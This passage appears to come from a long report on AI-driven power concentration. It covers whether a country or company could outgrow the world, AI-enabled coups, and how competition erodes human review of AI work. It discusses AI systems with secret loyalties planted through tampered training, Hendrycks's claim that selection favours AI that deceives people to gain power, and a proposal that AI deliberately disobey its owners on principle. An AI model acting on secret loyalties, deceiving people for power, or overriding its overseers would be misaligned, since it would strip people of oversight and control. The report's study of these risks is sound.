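A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might then face a breakaway by some of its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody form a bloc in the first place. He thinks the danger would not deter everyone. A bloc of democracies might trust that no smaller group within it would find an equally strong reason to break away, and a single country's government can stop half its economy from splitting off. The government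 can do this only as long as it is stronger than the companies it would have to restrain.

### How fast rivals can copy

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others, much more seriously. A leader has to make discoveries that followers can copy, which is partly why Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

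Suppose that every discovery spreads at once between the two blocs, so that both grow at a rate set by their combined output of 100. After nine years the larger bloc produces 600 and the smaller 400, and the split is still 60 to 40. If both blocs had kept their discoveries secret, the larger bloc's share would have risen to 68%, but it would be producing only 130, less than a quarter as much.

Few businesses would choose that trade for themselves. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. In his example, American AI teaches workers in Germany how to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany, so much of the new industry would grow outside the United States. If several American companies were competing for the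 work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

The American government could ban such sales, but a ban would make the country poorer in the short run and might shift the business to Chinese companies. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is that a coalition of the United States and its allies extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try to stop diffusion. He is less certain about diffusion than about any other part of his argument.

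The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the essay, arguing that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If AI let one country advance at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He also thought fewer secrets would leak, because AI systems would do the research and no human spy could join the team.

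Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than inventing, since copiers start with more clues. He also thought that companies give away far more by selling and publishing than spies steal. The two men turned out to have different situations in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of a country that reaches superintelligence some months before anyone else, while AI systems are rapidly improving their own software. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead at such a time might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that reverse engineering could then be too slow.

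Davidson and Kokotajlo still differed over what would happen when the burst of software progress ended. Davidson expected software improvements to run out, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If new factories and robots took many more years to spread, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the burst, so that the leader could own more than half of the world's useful production before its rivals had comparable AI. He thought even a country as small as Israel might manage this with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson found such outcomes plausible but was less confident in them than Kokotajlo was.

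A six-month lead can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast the economy grows. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one always six months behind the other. If output doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, the leader is only about 1% larger. If output doubles every two years, the leader is 19% larger and has 54% of their combined output. If output doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as large and has 98%. Diffusion therefore protects the follower only if copying time shrinks along with the leader's doubling time.

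They also disagreed about who would benefit from factories abroad. Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonisers built many of their mines, plantations and railways on other people's land, often through trade, without giving up control. Davidson found the analogy chilling, but noted that the German government could at least tax a factory on German soil. In practice, that would depend on whether the owner's home country was strong enough to forbid it.

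### Unclaimed resources and space

A leader might also grow by taking what nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest unclaimed resource is energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that learned to collect the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

Space could matter even if every country took only its fair share. Suppose that faster growth has given one country 90% of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up, ending its dominance. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's energy while it is ahead, it keeps that advantage after everyone has the same technology. Davidson thinks the leader could probably make its position permanent in this way.

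Davidson leaves open whether a country could use space to become dominant. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries foresee what would happen if it took everything. To claim more, it would need some advantage from arriving first, such as the ability to occupy the best sites and keep later arrivals out. Davidson suggests that the leader might calm its rivals with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. Such a promise faces Fearon's commitment problem, because the country making it would soon be strong enough to break it with few consequences. Rivals who understood that would have reason to interfere early, while they could still reach the leader's launch sites.

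### Whether one company could do it

Companies are smaller than countries but better coordinated. A company can refuse every sale that would help its competitors copy it, whereas a government would have to stop thousands of firms from making such sales. Davidson therefore thinks a company might find it easier than a country to keep its technology from spreading. He considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the rest of the world.

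A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson imagines one that automates its own research before anyone else and uses the resulting lead to attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, but would have few factories, vehicles or machines for acting on it.

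Acquiring those is the harder step. Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company has bought $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its factories and robots could build copies of themselves once a month, nine doublings would turn the $1 trillion into $512 trillion. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that he should have started counting after the burst of software progress, when the company would have better AI to design its machines, and that this made success more plausible.

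He and Kokotajlo also argued about the company's suppliers. ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips, so Davidson thought it could demand a large part of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage every other project for years, leaving ASML with nobody else to wait for. After working through a rough model, Davidson still thought the company was unlikely to succeed. The most plausible route he found started with $250 billion of capital and a lead of about six months, with robots doubling every month at first. Six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion, so the doublings would have to become much faster.

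Governments would see most of this coming. A company about to own more industry than the rest of the world combined could also arm itself, which would give its own government a strong reason to step in. The company would have to hold off antitrust cases and new laws as it grew, perhaps by making officials dependent on its services.

### Leads in AI models have been short

The AI industry offers some evidence on how long leads last at present, though nobody can yet observe an economy that doubles in a month. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98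 days.

This rapid turnover is weaker evidence against monopoly than it looks, because Epoch AI counted models rather than companies. When OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini after 96 days, that counted as a change of leader, although OpenAI held first place for 194 days without a break. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, however small. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The turnover therefore suggests that several companies are close together, more than that any of them is overtaking the others by much.

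The spread of AI capabilities is easier to see in open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones and scored about 8 points lower. The delay had grown slightly from around three months in October 2025.

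The delay also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, lists a delay of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

China's position is similar, partly because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. By Epoch AI's count, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months (the range is four to 14). The gap seemed to shrink in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects reported that the model came third on a widely used index of general intelligence, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Moonshot had far fewer resources. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*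 (2026) described the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind.

These reports conflict less than they seem to. Amodei was describing the most dangerous cyber capabilities, whereas Moonshot's model did well on general tests. Epoch AI later found a lag of six to seven months for open-weight models in cyber, which falls within Amodei's range, and that figure is based on GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese. A follower can be close to the leader on most tasks and still be half a year behind on the ones that matter most in a conflict.

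A model can also score well on tests without being useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) contend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a sensation in January 2025. They find that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind most of Anthropic's recent growth. If they are right, the capabilities spreading between developers now include ones that people pay for. Lower prices help these models spread. According to Axios, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks at as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

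All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If a developer kept its best system for its own use, its lead could grow without showing up in public rankings, and outsiders could not copy the system by querying it.

### Chips and data centres have fewer owners

Control of the inputs to AI is more concentrated than control of the models. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share came from chips it designed, while the other four companies relied mainly on Nvidia.

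Spending has also risen quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release a little over three years earlier. The largest sites are becoming too expensive for most companies to match. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho expects leading developers to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips.

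Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have often had the leading model, rent almost all their computing power from these large chip owners. It estimates that OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A chip owner without the best model could therefore still decide who gets to train the next leading model.

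Nvidia has similar power because it supplies chips to most of the companies that rent out computing power, but it also depends on them. Its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to its disclosures to investors, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates. If one of them moved to its own chips, as Google largely has, Nvidia would lose a significant amount of revenue. Because a dominant supplier and a few large buyers can each hurt the others, it is harder for any one of them to gain a monopoly.

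If computing power decided which companies win, concentration in the inputs to AI would still lead to concentration among model developers. Ho examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up for the shortfall. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho doubts that poorer companies will find better methods faster, because testing new methods takes a great deal of computing power and richer companies can pay more for talent.

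Copying helps the poorer companies more, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. Even a company that understood a rival's discovery on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Rich companies can also copy what poorer ones publish.

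Ho considers distillation the most promising approach. In distillation, a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with its Claude models. Ho guesses that this could reduce the computing power needed to get close to the leaders by a factor of several, though probably not ten, and that distilled models may do better on standard tests than in general use. He concludes that companies with so much less computing power probably can't compete fully at the frontier, but stresses that the evidence is thin.

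Kimi K3, released three months after he wrote this, came closer to the leading models than one would expect from his argument. According to Interconnects, distillation from American models probably played at most a small part in its performance. One strong release doesn't overturn his view, because a follower can catch up for a few weeks and then fall behind again when the leaders release their next models. But it does show that a large advantage in computing power has not yet produced a lasting monopoly on the best models.

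That could change if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. A company with ten times as many chips could then run ten times as many AI systems doing research, so its advantage in computing power would also help it produce more ideas. In April 2026 Ho thought that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and he expected them to become more important within a few years. They could widen the gap between companies even if each company's share of the world's chips stayed the same. To turn that advantage into the monopoly Davidson describes, a developer such as OpenAI would also have to get hold of most of the world's chips. The companies that own those chips are building rival models or have large stakes in the developers that rent from them.

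## What happens to everyone else if one human-led group wins

Suppose one group gets so far ahead that no rival can restrain it. The winner could be a company, a government or a faction inside either one, and its AI does what the winner intends. What happens to everyone else then depends on whether anyone can restrain the winner from inside and, if no one can, on what the winner chooses to do.

### Why rulers have needed other people

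A ruler cannot collect taxes, guard prisons and fight wars alone. Thousands of officials and soldiers have to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Other large undertakings also depend on cooperation. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organisation has to persuade many people that its work is good, or at least tolerable.

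A few soldiers have sometimes been enough to seize a country. 80,000 Hours mentions coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only 10 in Ghana. The plotters only had to stop the rest of the army from acting together against them, and other units may have hesitated because they feared bloodshed or could not tell who was winning. But once in office, the new rulers still needed many people, including clerks, engineers and police, to turn up for work, as rulers always have.

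Obedient AI could do the work of people who might refuse orders. A conscript told to fire on a crowd may hold back because he recognises his neighbours in it, but an armed drone that does what its operator intends will fire. Software that processes arrests or drafts decrees would likewise carry out orders that an official might refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three main risk factors. First, developers might make AI systems loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the law. A president whose military AI answered to him personally could use it to stay in office after losing an election. Second, AI systems might have secret loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while working for somebody else, such as the head of an AI company or a foreign spy who had tampered with the training. Third, a handful of people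 might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Secret loyalties are the most speculative of these. 80,000 Hours, whose profile Hadshar also wrote, notes that researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden objectives, but that these are so far basic and easy to detect. Auditors might miss better-hidden ones if a company gave them too little access, or if their own AI were much weaker than the system they were testing. An undetected loyalty could spread widely because AI systems help build their successors and most customers rely on a few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs.

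Armies have not yet handed anything like this much control to AI. The profile cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 30% chance that some G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. One such weapon would be far less capable than an automated army that could hold a capital city.

80,000 Hours points out that would-be dictators may hesitate to rely on AI if they suspect it could turn on them. This safeguard weakens as engineers get better at making AI do what its operator wants, and it disappears if we assume the AI always obeys.

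### How a race abroad concentrates power at home

A government that is racing a foreign rival has good reasons to create these conditions itself. To stop the rival from stealing its research, it moves the work to a few guarded sites and tells the public little. Emergency powers also appeal to it because they let officials direct companies or take over data centres without waiting for a new law. Each measure may be a sensible defence against the rival, but together they put a small group in control of the most powerful AI, with few outsiders able to watch them.

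The Manhattan Project shows how far such secrecy can go. Even Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn what it was building until after he became president in April 1945.

80,000 Hours imagines how the process might unfold with AI. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, automates AI research, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The American government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it places all AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

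By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Most citizens ask personal AI advisers made by the merging companies, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035, the executives could openly take control of the council, but they don't need to.

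The scenario is fiction, and it relies on secret loyalties that nobody detects. Its use of the foreign threat is more believable. At each step, fear of China gave anyone who might have objected a reason to keep quiet.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give this danger as one reason not to race to build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American project to build it, trusts US constitutional checks and balances to limit the winner's power. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to overwhelm foreign armies would give the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it a similar advantage over the rest of the country. They argue that a successful coup would become far more likely, and that liberal democracy would survive only through the goodwill and competence of those in control.

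The United States is a partial counterexample, because it was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and it remained a democracy. A decisive weapon against foreign armies does not necessarily help a government against its own citizens. Atomic bombs could not replace police or civil servants, so the president still depended on millions of people who could refuse unlawful orders. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore strong for superintelligence, which could do the work of police and civil servants as well as soldiers, but much weaker for a narrow military system, such as one that only tracked enemy submarines.

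Katzke and Futerman suggest that a safer AI system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. It would sometimes deliberately disobey its owner. Designing it would take years of work in law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and a race leaves little time for that. Someone would also have to check that the finished system contained the principles the public had agreed to, which is hard if the project is secret.

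Handing the AI project to the government would not remove the risk of a power grab. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### Who loses power, and in which sense

If, for example, a faction inside the American government won, Americans and people in other countries would lose different protections against it. Americans outside the faction would lose the protection of courts and elections if the faction could ignore both. People in other countries never had a vote in the United States, but their own governments have been able to bargain with it, and a decisive advantage would end that. The faction could therefore dominate both groups.

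Whether the faction also incapacitates people, by taking away what they need to build a decent life, depends on how it treats them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In one of its examples, the AI has its own goals but still depends on something a small group controls. The group does well until the AI hardly needs the group, while everyone else does well only if the group treats them well. By Bales's definition, humanity as a whole still isn't disenfranchised.

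Poorer countries have the least to bargain with, because a country with no chips, data centres or leading AI company has nothing the winner needs to stay ahead. An anonymous respondent quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the north, because richer actors could make decisions and respond much faster. This is one person's judgement, not a result of the survey, but it fits the argument.

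The outlook is better if one or more democracies win. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the hopeful case that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. They could also redistribute the profits of automation through tax credits for workers or a universal basic income.

This works only if elections still decide who commands the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for people to limit what their government can do, since a government that acts against them will lose office. A government can also limit what the people do, for instance by restricting free speech, and having better AI than the public would make this easier. If the army's AI takes its orders from the president personally, rather than from whoever lawfully holds office, an election he loses has no effect unless he chooses to respect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas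 and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might also lose influence without any coup, if AI replaced so much human work that voting and consumer choice stopped having much effect.

Even a perfectly democratic winner answers only to its own voters. Davidson's coalition of the United States and its allies, which could outgrow everyone else, contains about one-eighth of the world's people. The other seven-eighths would live under a power they could not vote out. The coalition could give them seats in a common parliament, or rights that its own AI systems would enforce even against its leaders. These protections would end the coalition's domination of everyone else only if it could not abolish them at will. Bales mentions that groups of AI systems might similarly set up institutions to stop their members from using power over humans illegitimately.

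### Whether the winners would share

The most hopeful objection is that sharing might cost the winners very little. World output is about $110 trillion a year. Suppose AI multiplies it by a hundred. The winners could then end poverty by giving each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people $20,000 a year, which would cost $164 trillion, or 1.5% of the total. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people might then live better than the richest do today, if the powerful allowed it.

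But a winner rich enough to share easily still needs a reason to do it. *Human-AI Mutualism* states a condition under which dependence alone protects people from an AI that does not care about them: what the AI would lose without them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, must exceed the share they need. The same reasoning applies to a selfish human ruler. Suppose his subjects' work is worth 60 to him, he would lose 20 putting down a revolt, and he would have to give up 50 to provide them with a decent life. He would lose 80 by refusing, so he provides it. Now suppose obedient AI takes over the work and the policing, so that he no longer needs his subjects' labour and would lose only 5 putting down a revolt. He now loses less by refusing. Even if he also became a hundred times richer and the 50 became trivial to him, he would still keep more by refusing.

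Abundance reduces the amount of goodwill required, but some is still necessary. A ruler who cared only slightly about strangers might give up 1.5% of his wealth for them, even if he would never give up half. This is the best reason for optimism about what winners would do, and it deserves some weight.

The behavior of rich people and countries today is a reason for caution about assuming that a winning group would provide for everyone else because it could easily afford to. According to 80,000 Hours' profile, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Even if they had nothing, giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, or 0.8% of world output. The world can afford this and has not done it. Money is not the only obstacle, since aid also has to reach people living under corrupt governments or in war zones. A ruler with millions of capable AI workers could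 probably deliver it. Still, low cost by itself has not been enough to get people this help.

How everyone else fares also depends a lot on what the winners want. Winners who want comfort and admiration will run out of things to buy, and then have little reason to take what others need, but those who want to fill the solar system with data centres will keep needing more resources. *Human-AI Mutualism* observes that humans need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. An income of $20,000 would buy little if the winners had bid up the price of farmland and electricity. Winning might ease the competition for resources, because a group without rivals no longer has to put everything it owns into staying ahead.

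Permanent power might also make rulers less brutal. Many autocrats jail critics because they fear losing office, and 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler who could never lose it would have no rational motive to torture dissidents. But spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, which is hard to explain as an attempt to stay in power.

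The winner's character matters more when nothing restrains them. People willing to stage a coup are probably more ruthless than average. Someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race, but 80,000 Hours doubts that this is likely. The leaders of a company that wins by selling better products, or of an elected government that wins a race, have not been selected for ruthlessness in the same way and could start out with quite ordinary morals. The danger is that they later break a promise to the public because keeping it has become inconvenient and breaking it has no consequences.

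If the winners were generous and remained so, their subjects would be rich and safe. On Pettit's account they would still be dominated, because everything they had would depend on the winners' goodwill. They would have reason to flatter the winners and avoid annoying them, however kind the winners had been. 80,000 Hours adds that a narrow group would impose a narrow set of values. If the Romans had been able to make their moral views permanent, slavery would presumably still be legal.

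Some philosophers would not find this troubling, because they value political power only for protecting people from harm. On their view, the subjects of a reliably benevolent ruler would lack nothing important. The disagreement is then about whether the ruler would stay benevolent, since the subjects would have no way to correct one who changed.

A single winner would bring some benefits even to people who never chose it. 80,000 Hours lists the end of competitive pressure to neglect safety, a lower risk of war between great powers, and fewer people with access to the most dangerous technology. Bostrom hoped for these benefits, among others, from a singleton. But they arrive only after someone has won, and until then a contest for permanent control gives everyone more reason to take risks.

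### What would make the outcome last

The claim that people would lose power permanently needs its own argument, because even when a dictatorship is a disaster for the people who live through it, their children may recover if it collapses after ten years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power alone establishes neither a catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims otherwise must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it fail. For the loss to be permanent, there must also be no realistic way to restore what people had, and a failure to recover by some date does not prove this.

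Sienicki and Sienicki apply their test to humanity's influence over civilisation and don't specify how that influence is divided among people. Their definition, like Bales's concept of disenfranchisement, might therefore not cover rule by a world dictator. But their demand for an explanation applies equally to the billions of people the dictator would rule.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why the usual ways of ending a dictatorship might fail. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if AI did all the economic and military work, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death. And a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemy to bring it down.

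The regime might last even if other states survived. AI could let states make permanent commitments, and 80,000 Hours suggests that one state might use threats to make others commit to recognising its government for ever. Such commitments could prevent the wars that Fearon traces to states' inability to commit credibly to agreements, but they could also permanently protect a tyrant from outside pressure.

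For a regime to last many centuries, AI would have to reduce its risk of falling almost to zero. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, it must keep the yearly risk to about one in ten thousand. No government in history has come close to that level of security, so AI would have to remove nearly every way in which governments have fallen, including those that start within the leadership.

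Quarrels among the winners may be the hardest check on their power to remove. Suppose twelve people jointly command the AI, and it follows the majority. Seven of them could expel the other five, and then four of the seven could expel the remaining three. Each member has a reason to act before the others do, and one who fears being expelled might offer to restore the public's rights in return for support. That offer would be useful only if the public still had some way to help. The group could prevent these expulsions by requiring all twelve to agree to any use of force, but then a single member with a conscience could block it.

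A ruler must also decide whom his AI will obey after he dies. It can start obeying an heir, who may be kinder or more foolish than he was, and who might choose to give power back. Over a thousand years, dozens of successions would each give the regime a chance to change course. The ruler can prevent this by ordering the AI to enforce his wishes for ever and to ignore anyone who tries to change them. The outcome would then last much longer. Humanity would arguably still have influence through the dead man's instructions, but no living person, including his heirs, could direct the AI or have any say over where civilisation goes.

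## How competition leads human leaders to hand decisions to AI

The second branch depends on premise 3, that competition forces leaders to hand decisions to AI and to cut what serves people. A director who hands over decisions may also lose control of spending, because she can hardly direct money towards anyone if she no longer understands what her company does.

### How a human check disappears

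Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to write a change to a company's software, and a colleague needs two hours to review it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the job takes three hours instead of ten, and two of the three are review. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would save only one more hour, whereas dropping the review would save two. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that don't will limit how fast the whole process can go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more and more code.

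Other kinds of work could follow the same path. At first, AI drafts recommendations and managers decide what to do. Most of the recommendations are good, so the managers approve nearly all of them, and approval becomes the slowest step. A company that stops requiring approval can act sooner and with fewer staff. Its rivals must then match its speed or risk losing customers.

A company saves money by dropping human review of AI decisions when the review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose reviewing a decision costs $20 in wages and delay, the AI gets one decision in 100 badly wrong, reviewers catch half of these mistakes, and each mistake costs the company $1,000. Review then prevents an average of $5 in losses per decision, so the company is better off without it. If the AI got one decision in ten wrong, review would prevent $50 in losses per decision and the company would keep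 it. More accurate AI therefore weakens the case for review, even if reviewers still catch the same share of mistakes.

Competition can make human review of AI decisions too expensive to keep. Suppose a review costs a company $20 and saves it $50. If a faster competitor can win the sale while the reviewer is still reading, the cost might rise to $100, and the review is no longer worth keeping. The company's calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders, unless courts or customers make the company pay for it.

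*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gave an early account of this process, in a story that Hendrycks calls speculative. In the story, people check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save time. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed briefs finds it easier to ask for a whole new campaign. To carry out such open-ended instructions, the AI may need a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI lose out to their competitors.

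Hendrycks sees this as a form of natural selection, which can act on AI systems, as it does on living things, if the systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they succeed. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish and will deceive people to gain power. The assumption of obedience rules out AI that deceives its own owner, but still allows the AI in his example, which does what its owner asked.

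Competition could also reduce human control without any director changing her mind, if companies with fewer human checks grow faster than the rest. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps its human checks and grows by 10% a year, while the other drops them and grows by 20%. After ten years, the second is 2.4 times as large and has 70% of their combined sales, so most of the business runs without human checks. This requires the faster company to keep its advantage for years and avoid any mistake that would wipe out its gains.

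The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), explains why leaders would accept such risks. Companies hope to capture a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output by replacing human labour. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Each believes that intelligence brings power and that it would use this power best. Aguirre thinks AI would end up with the power instead, because systems that were faster, smarter and cheaper than people would come to make the decisions.

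Part of Aguirre's argument depends on AI having goals of its own, so that part doesn't apply to obedient AI. But he adds that many of the risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. Those risks arise if competition keeps leaders from waiting for slower human judgement. He would rather build AI tools that never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and he wants governments to enforce this with legal limits on computing power.

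### How approval becomes a formality

Speed alone can leave people in control only in name. If AI acts within seconds, nobody has time to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. At Anthropic, a software monitor checks every action by the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) before it happens, usually within seconds. A person could not check these actions nearly as fast.

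Even slow decisions can overwhelm people if there are enough of them. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Spending ten seconds on each decision would have taken about 17,000 people working full time. The online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Software therefore selects the very small share of the agents' work that people see.

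Complexity is a separate problem from volume, because extra time doesn't help a reviewer who cannot follow the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect AI to produce more work than humans can oversee long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. But each problem can make the other worse. The paper cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who learned it without AI. A company that lets AI do the work may therefore end up without people who can check it.

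They also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no choice but to ask a second copy of the company's model to read the code the first had written. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. If the second copy makes a mistake, the staff may have no independent way to notice.

As a company comes to rely on the AI, it also loses more by stopping it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The engineer could have stopped Claude at any moment, but doing the same work without it would have been impractical.

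### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how review changes under pressure comes from one software company, where a second developer normally reads each proposed change before the company adds it to its code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of changes they added to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there from January 2024 to April 2026.

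| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed changes per active developer per month** | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| **Share with any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Share with an automated AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |
| **Share with a written comment from a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |
| **Share merged** | 91% | 85% |

The company met its target in the tenth month. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Towards the end, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

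AI caused only part of the increase in output. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

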